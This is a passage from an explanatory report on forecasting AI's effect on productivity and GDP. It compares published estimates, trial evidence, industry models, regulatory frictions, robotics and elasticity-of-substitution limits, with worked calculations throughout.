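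Arnon mainly changes the exposed share, which he puts at 40% instead of Acemoglu's 20%. Eloundou and colleagues had also rated how much of each task AI could do, in five categories. They gave the middle category, where AI could do 50% to 90% of the task, a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu read that score as "AI can do 50% of the work" and left the category out, because he only counted tasks where AI could do more than half. Arnon includes it with a weight of 70%, the middle of the range. He also raises the weight of the next category, where AI could do 90% to 99% of the task, from 75% to 95%. The exposed share doubles because of these two changes, not because of new evidence about AI. Arnon's reading matches the original definitions, so 40% is the better estimate from these ratings.

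| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon, starting values | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of exposed work where AI pays | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 25% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% (Acemoglu's figure) | 57% |
| TFP gain once adoption is complete | 0.66% | 1.2% | 6.8% |

Arnon then assumes that the inputs grow. Over about two decades, the affected part of GDP rises from just under 10% to about 15%, partly because the exposed industries grow faster than the rest. The labor cost saving eventually rises from 25% to 40%. With the same labor share, the gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.535 = 3.2%. To get the gain in a given year, he also multiplies by an adoption rate, which the other two forecasts don't include. His estimate for 2035 is only 1.5% because firms are still adopting AI then and the inputs are still growing.

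### What trials show about savings per task

In a randomized trial, researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with workers who didn't get it. Some of the results most often used in forecasts are below. In the customer service study, which wasn't randomized, the firm introduced the tool gradually, so researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it.

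| Work and tool | Reported result | Time saved per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service with an AI assistant | 14% higher completion rate | 12% |
| Short professional writing with ChatGPT | 40% less time, 18% better quality | 40% |
| One JavaScript task with GitHub Copilot | 56% less time | 56% |
| Software development at three companies with GitHub Copilot | 26% more tasks completed | 21% |
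| Consulting tasks with GPT-4 | 25% faster, 12% more tasks completed | 20–25% |

The last column converts the results to time saved. If a worker gets 14% more done in an hour, each piece of work takes 1 ÷ 1.14 of the time, a saving of 12%. Forecasters often average output gains and time savings as if they were the same. The difference is small for a 14% gain but large for bigger ones, since an 80% time saving means five times the output per hour.

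The five savings average about 30%, or about 25% without the two coding studies. Researchers study coding more than its share of the economy would justify. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, an early meta-analysis of 32 studies, lists it as the most common task, with 10 studies. Arnon uses an average of about 25%, but two of the seven studies on his list measured hiring outcomes, such as how many applicants got a job, rather than labor cost savings.

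The company trials are probably the most relevant to forecasts, because developers were doing their normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Completed tasks rose by 26% on average, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

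Short experiments may show larger savings partly because of how participants used the tools. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a research brief, suggests that many participants pasted in the AI's output with few changes. That might be fine for a practice memo, but a worker responsible for the result would usually spend longer checking it.

Savings on one step can also be much larger than savings on the whole job. MIT Sloan reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which autocomplete tools increased coding activity by 40%. But developers still have to organize the code, submit it for review, merge it and release it. If programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code, as Claude estimates in a study by Anthropic, speeding up that part by 40% saves less than 7% of their working time.

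METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced software developers down. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR reported a follow-up with newer tools in early 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR expects that these estimates of the time saved are too low, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This kind of trial will get harder to run as more people refuse to work without AI.

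### Savings in Claude conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, Anthropic, 2025) found much larger time savings than most trials. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take a professional without AI, and how long they took the user with Claude. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

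To get a national figure, Tamkin and McCrory matched conversations to O*NET tasks and had Claude estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to each task. They weighted occupations by total wages, assumed no savings on tasks that didn't appear in their sample, and assumed that everyone adopts AI for the other tasks within ten years. They estimate that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate. Software developers account for 19% of the gain.

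The estimate also uses logarithms to measure savings. An 80% saving counts as the logarithm of 5, or about 1.6, twice the 0.8 in the simple formula. Ten years at 1.8% is a total of about 18%, so if every saving were 80%, the estimate would only need savings on about 11% of paid working time (0.18 ÷ 1.6). Logarithms are right if firms do about five times as much of a task when its cost falls by 80%. If firms did no more of the task than before, the same savings would add only about 0.9 points a year.

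Claude's time estimates are reasonable but rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, the rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude saw only each task's title and description. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and overestimates were more common overall. A correlation can't confirm the 80% figure, because Claude could rank tasks well while overstating how long all of them take.

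Several other things push usage estimates above trial results:

- A conversation doesn't include the work that comes after it. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends 45 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving is 30%.
- People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at. In a trial, researchers choose the tasks or pick at random when workers can use AI.
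- Users don't always replace work they would have done anyway. One kind of task in the sample was curriculum development that Claude thought would take 4.5 hours without AI. Many users would probably have settled for something simpler.
- Most of the trials used older models, so part of the difference is real progress.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies the same method to coding agents, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. METR calculates this ratio for each person and day, which should at least account for work that continues over several sessions.

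Anthropic has since lowered its own estimate. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, accounts for how often Claude succeeds at a task, since a quick answer that doesn't work saves no time. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, this reduces the annual gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points. *AI Economics (2026)* contrasts Anthropic's range of 0.7 to 1.8 points with Acemoglu's 0.06, but Anthropic's figures measure labor productivity and Acemoglu's measures TFP. Converted to TFP, Anthropic's range is about 0.4 to 1.1 points, or 6 to 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

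A forecast can use an 80% saving only for the kind of work people already give to Claude, and only after a deduction for checking and failures. Multiplying it by the whole exposed share would assume that AI helps just as much with tasks people have chosen not to use it for. The 25% to 30% saving from trials is a safer starting point for a broad exposed share, though it probably understates what current models can do.

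### From TFP to output per hour

A TFP gain makes equipment more productive, so firms buy more of it, and this capital deepening raises output per hour further. If capital earns 40% of income and capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour, then

labor productivity gain = TFP gain + 0.4 × labor productivity gain

which is where the rule of dividing by labor's share (here 0.6) comes from. For Acemoglu's forecast, the first 0.66% leads to enough investment to add another 0.26% (0.4 × 0.66%). The extra output leads to more investment, which adds 0.11%, and so on until the total reaches 1.1%. That is the low end of Acemoglu's forecast for GDP. The high end, 1.6%, requires capital to grow faster than output.

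Tamkin and McCrory convert in the opposite direction, multiplying 1.8 points of labor productivity by labor's share to get about 1.1 points of TFP. They give the share as 0.64, but their more exact TFP figure, 1.08, implies 0.60.

The calculation therefore uses a labor share twice. Acemoglu multiplies by labor's share of the cost of exposed tasks, because AI saves labor but not the equipment used with it. Converting TFP to labor productivity then requires dividing by labor's share of income in the whole economy. The two steps nearly cancel, so a forecaster going from savings in working time to output per hour can skip both.

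Capital deepening also takes time. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital can't fully adjust by 2030, so part of the gain goes to the owners of existing capital as higher returns. Dividing by labor's share gives the eventual gain, which is too high for a forecast of the next few years.

### Frozen inputs and missing channels

Critics of Acemoglu mostly accept his formula. They object that he assumes AI's capabilities and prices will stay at their early levels for ten years, and that he sets several other sources of growth to zero. According to AI Frontiers, the disagreement is about whether AI's current limits on complex work are permanent.

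The first objection has become stronger since 2024, because the exposure ratings date from 2023 and the savings come from trials of early chatbots. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review, that coding agents are too new to appear in the data. Correcting only the two weakest inputs, using Arnon's 40% for exposure and 50% for the profitable share, gives 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 2.9%. That is more than four times Acemoglu's forecast, even though it keeps his original savings estimate. Acemoglu could reply that profitable uses take years to spread. That is true, but slow adoption belongs in its own term, as in Arnon's version.

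Acemoglu also leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do, such as fraud detection or stock control, because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier software and robots took over. That describes chatbots fairly well, but it is less accurate for the same technology inside a robot or a fraud detection system.

It also leaves out what happens after AI takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti argue that replacing a worker with a machine may bring little gain at first, because firms switch as soon as the costs are equal. The main gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that machines have improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year across sectors. If AI fully took over Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy and then improved that much faster than workers, it would add about 0.14 points a year (0.046 × 3), twice his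 whole forecast. The real figure would be lower because AI will only assist with much of this work, but it would be hard to justify assuming that the gain is zero.

Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate also leaves out new tasks and products. He worries that many of them will be harmful, such as manipulative advertising and misinformation. He estimates that products like these could raise GDP by about 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. This might be a good reason to leave them out of a forecast of well-being, but in a forecast of GDP they would add about three times as much as the 0.66%.

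Finally, Acemoglu assumes that AI won't lead to large scientific advances within ten years. Korinek and colleagues give this some support. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. They think this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out, so they say their 6.8% could be a lower bound. They warn, however, that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power behind AI, which could keep new firms out and reduce the gains.

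## Estimating industries one by one, including regulated and physical work

Acemoglu, Arnon, and Aghion and Bunel multiply averages for the whole economy. An industry model does the multiplication separately for each industry, such as software, hospitals and farms, and adds the results. The total can be higher or lower than the economy-wide estimate. An industry model can also trace savings from one industry to its customers and account for people spending less on whatever becomes cheaper.

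### Three industries worked through

The invented figures below describe a country with only three industries. The saving is a share of the combined cost of labor and capital on each task.

| | Software | Health care | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Task exposure | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| Diffusion share after ten years | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Cost saving per task | 30% | 25% | 20% |
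| Industry's gain | 14.4% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Contribution to the total | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Each industry's gain is exposure × diffusion × saving, so software's gain is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 14.4%. Weighting the three industries' gains by share of GDP gives 4.6% over ten years, or about 0.45 percentage points a year. Software is a fifth of this economy but produces almost two-thirds of the gain.

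Multiplying the national averages for exposure (40.5%), diffusion (33%) and savings (24.5%) gives 3.3%, more than a quarter below the industry-by-industry total. This figure is too low because the most exposed industry also adopts AI fastest and saves the most on each task.

National averages will also overstate the gain if rules keep adoption below average in law and medicine, where much of the work is exposed to AI. If adoption and savings are the same in every industry, both calculations give the same total, and splitting the economy into industries only shows where the gain comes from.

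### The OECD's industry model

In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD's 2024 forecast for the United States, Filippucci, Gal and Schief calculate each industry's gain from the same three factors as in the example. They take each industry's exposure from the 2023 ratings and use a 30% gain on exposed tasks in every industry. They then put the industry gains into equations for how industries buy from each other and how customers respond to prices.

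They ran five scenarios:

| Scenario | Gain per exposed task | What counts as exposed | Adoption after ten years | Demand, workers and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | 30% | Tasks for 2023 chatbots | 23% | Flexible |
| High adoption | 30% | Also tasks that need extra software | 40% | Flexible |
| Uneven adoption | 30% | Also tasks that need extra software | 40% on average | Rigid |
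| Concentrated gains | 100% in the most exposed industries, 14% elsewhere | Tasks for 2023 chatbots | 40% | Rigid |
| Robotics | 30% | Also tasks that need extra software, and physical tasks | 40% | Rigid |

In the flexible scenarios, customers buy more of whatever gets cheaper, and workers and capital can move between industries. In the rigid ones, customers hardly respond to prices, and workers and capital stay where they are.

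The low-adoption scenario adds 0.25 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and the high-adoption scenario adds 0.6. Faster adoption accounts for more of the difference than wider exposure. Raising adoption from 23% to 40% multiplies the gain by 1.7, and including the tasks that need extra software multiplies it by about another 1.4.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief divide each result into a direct effect within industries, an extra gain from cheaper inputs, and a loss from the Baumol effect, which arises if industries with small gains take up a growing share of spending. The loss is small in the two flexible scenarios. When gains are concentrated, it removes a third of the total, according to *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by the same economists. The robotics scenario has no loss because manual industries also gain. In their 2026 version, Filippucci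 and colleagues conclude that the loss stays small if either customers switch easily between products or workers and capital can move freely.

The direct effect probably accounts for nearly all of the 0.25 points. Bontadini and colleagues report that the OECD uses an exposed share of 35%. Multiplying that share by the adoption rate and the saving gives 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.23 = 2.4% over ten years, or 0.24 points a year. This is close to the industry model's 0.25 because the low-adoption scenario uses the same adoption rate and the same saving in every industry. Someone who needs only a rough US total could therefore skip the industry model, unless they expect adoption to differ a lot between industries.

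The gains for single industries vary far more than the totals. The column gives ten-year TFP gains of 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining, and 15–20% in finance, professional services, and information and communication technology (ICT). The top figures must reflect faster adoption in those industries. Even if 80% of an industry's tasks are exposed, a 30% gain on those tasks at 40% adoption raises the industry's TFP by only 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 9.6%. A 15% gain would require about 63% adoption.

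A conference summary of the same work, in the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026), lists the industry gains as 0.1 to 3 percentage points and calls them cumulative, but they are more likely annual. They can't be ten-year totals, because the summary's national gain of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year adds up to 3% to 9% over a decade, which is one to three times the largest industry gain.

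### The 30% gain

The 30% matters because it multiplies every industry's result. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* lists seven studies with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the coding studies. But some of the studies report time saved and others report extra output. In the appendix, converting every result to extra output raises the averages to 57% and 41%.

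Their formula needs extra output per unit of input, so 41% would fit it better. That would raise the US forecast from 0.25–0.6 points a year to roughly 0.34–0.82. They keep 30% to be cautious, since trial results may not hold when whole companies adopt a tool. That's reasonable, but a forecaster who separately deducts for checking and failed attempts should start from 41% to avoid applying the same caution twice.

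They also apply the 30% to both labor and capital, while Acemoglu applies his saving only to labor, so their gain on an exposed task is about twice his 14.4%. They argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office. That argument works well for a programmer with a laptop but less well for a hospital, where a scanner costs the same however quickly the doctor writes up the scan.

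### When one industry's savings reach another

Suppose health care in the three-industry example buys software worth 5% of GDP. Its costs are then 55% of GDP, with 50% for its own labor and capital and 5% for software. AI saves 1.5% of GDP on health care's own work. Software also becomes 14.4% cheaper, which saves another 0.7% of GDP. Health care's costs fall by 2.2 ÷ 55 = 4.0%, compared with 2.7% without the cheaper software.

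The national gain is still 4.6%, because software's contribution already includes the 0.7%. Software firms made the saving and patients received part of it, so adding the 0.7% to the total would count it twice.

Input links do add to the total if AI also helps an industry get more out of what it buys, for example if hospitals throw away fewer drugs. An industry's gain then applies to its whole sales, and the formula becomes

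TFP gain = sum of (industry's sales ÷ GDP × industry's gain)

In the example, this is 0.20 × 14.4% + 0.55 × 3.0% + 0.30 × 0.6% = 4.7%. The weights add up to 1.05 because the software that hospitals buy is counted in both industries' sales. If firms bought as much from each other as the value they add, the weights would add up to 2, so using sales instead of shares of GDP could double a forecast.

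The equations in *Miracle or Myth* use the sales version, in which productivity multiplies everything an industry uses, including purchased inputs. To use savings in working time in equations like these, a forecaster first needs to multiply each industry's gain by the share of its costs that goes to its own labor and capital. This lowers the gain for health care from 3.0% to 2.7% and returns the national total to 4.6%.

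Models for other countries also include these links. In *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, Kuusi (2025) finds significant multiplier effects in Finland. AI adds less than 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in his baseline scenarios and more than 1 point with greater automation. His multipliers could be safely reused elsewhere only if gains were defined the same way.

Trade also spreads cheaper inputs between countries. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the OECD model to 76 economies that trade with each other. With medium-paced adoption, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income per person in OECD and G20 countries. In some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries, up to half of the gain comes from abroad. But AI in other countries isn't enough to make a country rich. When the model leaves one country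 without AI, its imports get cheaper, but its export earnings fall because competing foreign products get cheaper too.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumed 1.5 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth and used an industry model to estimate the effects. According to Cunningham's summary, GDP is almost 30% higher after ten years. The extra productivity growth alone compounds to only 16%, and capital deepening raises output further.

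*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues), which describes the BIS model, also found that an industry's exposure to AI is a poor guide to how much its output eventually grows, so forecasters shouldn't rank industries' expected growth by their exposure. A builder, for example, may gain more from richer customers than from using AI. For the same rise in national productivity, output grows twice as much when AI improves industries that make consumer goods as when it improves those that make investment goods.

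### Why the gains differ between countries

In the OECD's extension to the G7 countries, Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. These ranges cover three scenarios. The G7 countries gain 0.2 to 0.4 points a year with slow adoption and 2023 chatbots. They gain 0.5 to 1 point with medium-paced adoption and extra software, and 0.8 to 1.3 points if adoption is rapid.

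The industries that AI affects most (ICT services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services) make up about 25% of the US economy and 23% of the British one, compared with about 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. Filippucci and colleagues also expect 30% to 60% of US and British firms to use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% of French, Italian and Japanese firms.

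Adoption affects the productivity gain more than the mix of industries does. Suppose a country moves 10% of its GDP from industries with 30% exposure to industries with 80%. That shift, about the size of the gap between Japan and the United States, raises national exposure by only 5 points, say from 45% to 50%, and the gain by about a ninth. Doubling adoption from 15% to 30% doubles the gain. A separate calculation in *AI Meets Trade* also shows that adoption explains more of the differences between countries than industry mix does.

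*AI Meets Trade* counts only the future rise in adoption, since existing use may already have raised productivity. The earlier OECD forecasts counted the full level of adoption after ten years. If 9% of firms use AI now and 40% will in ten years, a forecast of growth from today should use the increase of 31 percentage points.

### Regulated work

The 2023 exposure ratings measure whether AI could speed up a task, not whether anyone is allowed to use it that way. AI Frontiers uses medical imaging as an example. AI reads images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state credentialing boards. The EU's AI Act also classes medical AI as high-risk, which adds requirements.

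The OECD's economists took their adoption rates from the spread of electricity, computers and mobile phones, and made no separate deduction for regulated industries. AI Frontiers therefore isn't quite right to attribute the OECD's low forecast to this kind of friction. *Miracle or Myth* mentions that legal uncertainty about who is accountable could hold back adoption, but doesn't estimate by how much.

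In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1% over five years. When they halve AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and industries subject to rules on professional qualifications, AI safety or data privacy, the estimated gain falls by over 30%.

The halving is an assumption, chosen as a middle ground between no effect and a complete block. If halving the exposure of regulated work removes 30% of the total gain, that work must account for about 60% of it. Readers who prefer a different assumption can scale the estimate accordingly. Cutting exposure by a quarter would remove about 15% of the gain, and a complete block would remove about 60%.

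The loss is small in absolute terms because the forecast gain is only 1% over five years, and 30% of that is 0.3%, or 0.06 percentage points a year. If the forecast were 1 point a year, a 30% loss would be 0.3 points a year. In *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), Misch and colleagues argue that larger gains depend on flexible regulation and on making it easier for firms to operate across the EU.

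Halving exposure is a crude way to represent rules, since different rules affect different parts of the formula:

| Type of rule | Example | Input to change |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A lawyer must review and sign advice that AI drafted | Cost saving per task |
| Liability | A hospital has doctors recheck AI's results because it would pay for a missed tumor | Cost saving per task, diffusion share |
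| Payment | An insurer pays for visits to a doctor but not for advice from AI | Diffusion share |
| Approval | A regulator must clear diagnostic software before anyone can sell it | Start of adoption |

Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a report. AI can draft the whole report in seconds, but the doctor is legally responsible for it and spends six minutes checking it, so AI saves 40% of the time. Checking should therefore reduce the estimated time saved, not the task's exposure rating, which is still correct.

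In education, staffing rules may limit productivity gains. If a school must have one teacher for every 25 pupils, AI that halves marking time might give teachers more time to prepare lessons, but the school still pays the same number of teachers. Pupils may learn more, though little of that will show up in GDP. Government offices can have a similar problem where the law entitles people to a decision by an official, because AI can prepare the file but can't close the case. Statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide, so an office that does the same work for less money can appear to produce less.

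Surveys of how many hospitals or law firms use AI already reflect the effects of regulation, so a forecaster who starts from them shouldn't also halve those industries' exposure to account for regulation. Halving exposure makes more sense with the OECD's single adoption rate for all industries.

Health care, a regulated industry, is about 18% of US GDP, and its share of jobs is rising. According to Haver Analytics, an economic data company, health care employment in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan has grown three to four times as fast as total employment since the end of 2023. A ten-year forecast that uses today's industry shares will therefore give health care too little weight.

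### A measured gain and a staged permission

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows that AI can save time in a regulated profession without making the work worse. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the time radiologists spent reading scans by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

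A 44% saving is larger than most office trials have found, but it applies only to reading scans. Screening also involves inviting women, taking the images and following up on suspicious results. If reading makes up a tenth of the program's cost, its total cost falls by 4.4%. A country that still requires two radiologists to read every scan would save almost nothing, though it might find more cancers.

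Regulators can also grant permission in steps. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

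If an ordinary acne visit takes a doctor ten minutes and checking the AI's prescription takes three, the doctor saves 70% of that time on each of the first 500 patients, although patients after the first 100 don't have to wait for approval. If the weekly sample then covers one prescription in twenty, the saving rises to more than 98%, even though the AI hasn't changed. A forecast based on the first stage would miss much of the eventual saving, and one based on the last stage would overestimate the current saving in states that haven't started.

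Utah's pilot also supports the argument that governments change rules when a technology works, which is the main reply to forecasts that treat regulation as a fixed limit. AI Frontiers adds that AI, unlike electricity or steam power, could speed up its own adoption by automating compliance work and streamlining approvals. This seems right for paperwork but is less convincing where regulators are waiting for evidence. AI can write up a cancer screening trial in an afternoon, but researchers must still wait until the next screening to count the cancers that appear in between.

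For a ten-year forecast, it's often better to treat regulation as a delay than as a permanent cut in exposure. If adoption would have risen steadily to 40% in ten years, a three-year delay leaves it at 28%, and the industry's gain in year ten is 30% smaller. But the industry can catch up later, which a permanent cut would rule out. A permanent cut makes more sense for work that people want a person to be responsible for, such as sentencing a defendant.

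### Construction and other physical work

In physical industries, the 2023 ratings mostly cover office work. Filippucci and colleagues put the exposure of construction at 10% to 20%, depending on how many office workers a country's construction firms employ. AI can help these workers estimate costs, plan deliveries and apply for permits. At 15% exposure, 40% adoption and a 30% gain, construction becomes 1.8% more productive over ten years.

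Even that may be too much to expect, given construction's record. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that output per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. They considered whether mismeasured prices explained the decline, but the number of homes built per worker had also stagnated or fallen. Architects and builders got computers, design software and mobile phones over the same fifty years, but these tools weren't enough to make building more productive.

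The record is weaker evidence about robots, because none of those tools laid bricks or installed pipes. Most forecasts, including Goldman Sachs' main estimate, leave robots out. The OECD included robots in one of its 2024 scenarios but dropped them in *AI Meets Trade*, because it's uncertain whether progress in generative AI will soon lead to breakthroughs in robotics and how much those breakthroughs would save.

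The 2024 robotics scenario is best read as a what-if calculation. Filippucci, Gal and Schief counted occupations as exposed to robots if they involve a lot of routine manual work. This measure suits factories, where machines repeat the same movement in the same place, better than building sites, which change every day. They also applied the 30% gain to physical tasks, although all the studies behind that figure measured computer work.

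The evidence available in 2026 doesn't yet justify including a large robotics gain in a central forecast. In May, AI Frontiers noted that robots still struggle to fold laundry and wash dishes. McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied AI adoption in manufacturing using US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, and presented their results at the American Economic Association's January 2026 meeting. Firms that adopted industrial AI invested more in robots and cut jobs, but their productivity and profits fell at first. Gains came later, and older firms had the largest losses.

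The data are from before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how good today's robots are. But they suggest that the losses from reorganizing a factory can exceed the gains for several years. If useful construction robots arrive in 2031, a forecast that ends in 2036 might include mostly the losses and only the beginning of the gains.

Robots also cost much more than a chatbot subscription. If a bricklaying robot replaces $60,000 of wages a year and costs $45,000 a year to own and run, the cost saving is 25%, even though the robot lays all the bricks. Output per hour worked rises much more than TFP, because most of that rise comes from using more capital. A forecaster who enters a 100% saving because nobody lays bricks by hand would estimate a TFP gain four times too large.

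In the three-industry example, the effect of adding robots depends heavily on adoption and savings per task. If robots raise construction's exposure from 15% to 60% and nothing else changes, construction's gain over the decade rises from 0.6% to 2.4%, and the national total rises from 4.6% to 5.1%. If construction firms also adopt AI as widely as software firms do and save as much on each task, construction gains 10.8% and the national total reaches 7.6%.

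## Working out how far slow tasks hold back the total

Bottom-up forecasts usually assume moderate savings on each task. If AI instead made some tasks almost free, total output would depend mostly on the tasks that still needed people and ordinary equipment. How much those tasks hold back the total depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily firms and customers shift from one task to another when relative costs change.

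### The elasticity of substitution

If one task gets 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Suppose an insurer can check claims at a desk or send someone to inspect the damage, and desk checks become 10% cheaper. At σ = 0.5, the insurer does about 5% more desk checks per inspection, so its spending on desk checks falls by about 5% relative to inspections. At σ = 1, the split of spending would stay the same, and above 1 it would shift toward desk checks.

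Growth models combine tasks with this formula:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and α₁ and α₂ are weights that add up to 1. At σ = 0.5 the exponents are both −1, so two tasks with equal weights give

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If two tasks both start at 1 and the second stays there, doubling the first raises output by 33%, multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%, and increasing it without limit raises output by 100%. Average speed works the same way. If you drive the second half of a trip at your usual speed, even an instant first half only doubles your average speed.

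The second task here is a weak link because it limits total output and the first task can't replace it. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Every task is a potential weak link when σ is below 1.

### The most that free tasks can add

Suppose AI makes some tasks free, and firms had been spending a share s of their money on them. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task that firms can have in unlimited amounts contributes zero to the sum inside the brackets. In a competitive economy, each task's part of that sum equals its share of spending. The sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its old size, and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

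new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This is the gain if the people and equipment that used to do the free tasks produce nothing else. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor and capital, and the gain becomes

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ | Gain if other inputs stay put | Gain if inputs move |
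|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 25% | 56% |

The 2% rows match an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would make Americans only 2% richer if σ = 0.5 and other inputs stay fixed. The 2% covers the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers at banks or hospitals. Counting those programmers would raise the gain, though probably not by enough to change Jones's point.

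The same reasoning is less convincing for cognitive work as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put cognitive work at a third of GDP and estimate that an unlimited amount would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. Jones's essay has since appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, the published version puts cognitive work at half of all inputs and gets a gain of 19%. Those two figures imply σ = 0.2.

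Both estimates use the formula in which other inputs don't move between tasks, so they assume that everyone who used to do cognitive work now produces nothing. If these workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the gains would be 78% and 138%. Many would be less productive, such as accountants who became electricians, so the real gain in each case would be between the original estimate and the higher figure. It would be near the low end at first and rise as people retrained and young people chose different careers.

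Most forecasts for the next ten years assume that AI makes tasks cheaper, not free. If the cost of the affected tasks falls by a fraction d and inputs can move, then

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s + s(1 − d)^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies this to a fifth of all spending:

| Cost saving | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 23% | 26% | 38% |
| 100% | 38% | 56% | No limit |

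σ hardly matters when savings are as small as those in most trials of AI tools, so weak links are not a good reason to expect a gain as small as Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years. Weak links matter much more for trend extrapolations, in which AI eventually does a large share of work at almost no cost.

### The Baumol effect

Weak links also gradually reduce growth through the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly.

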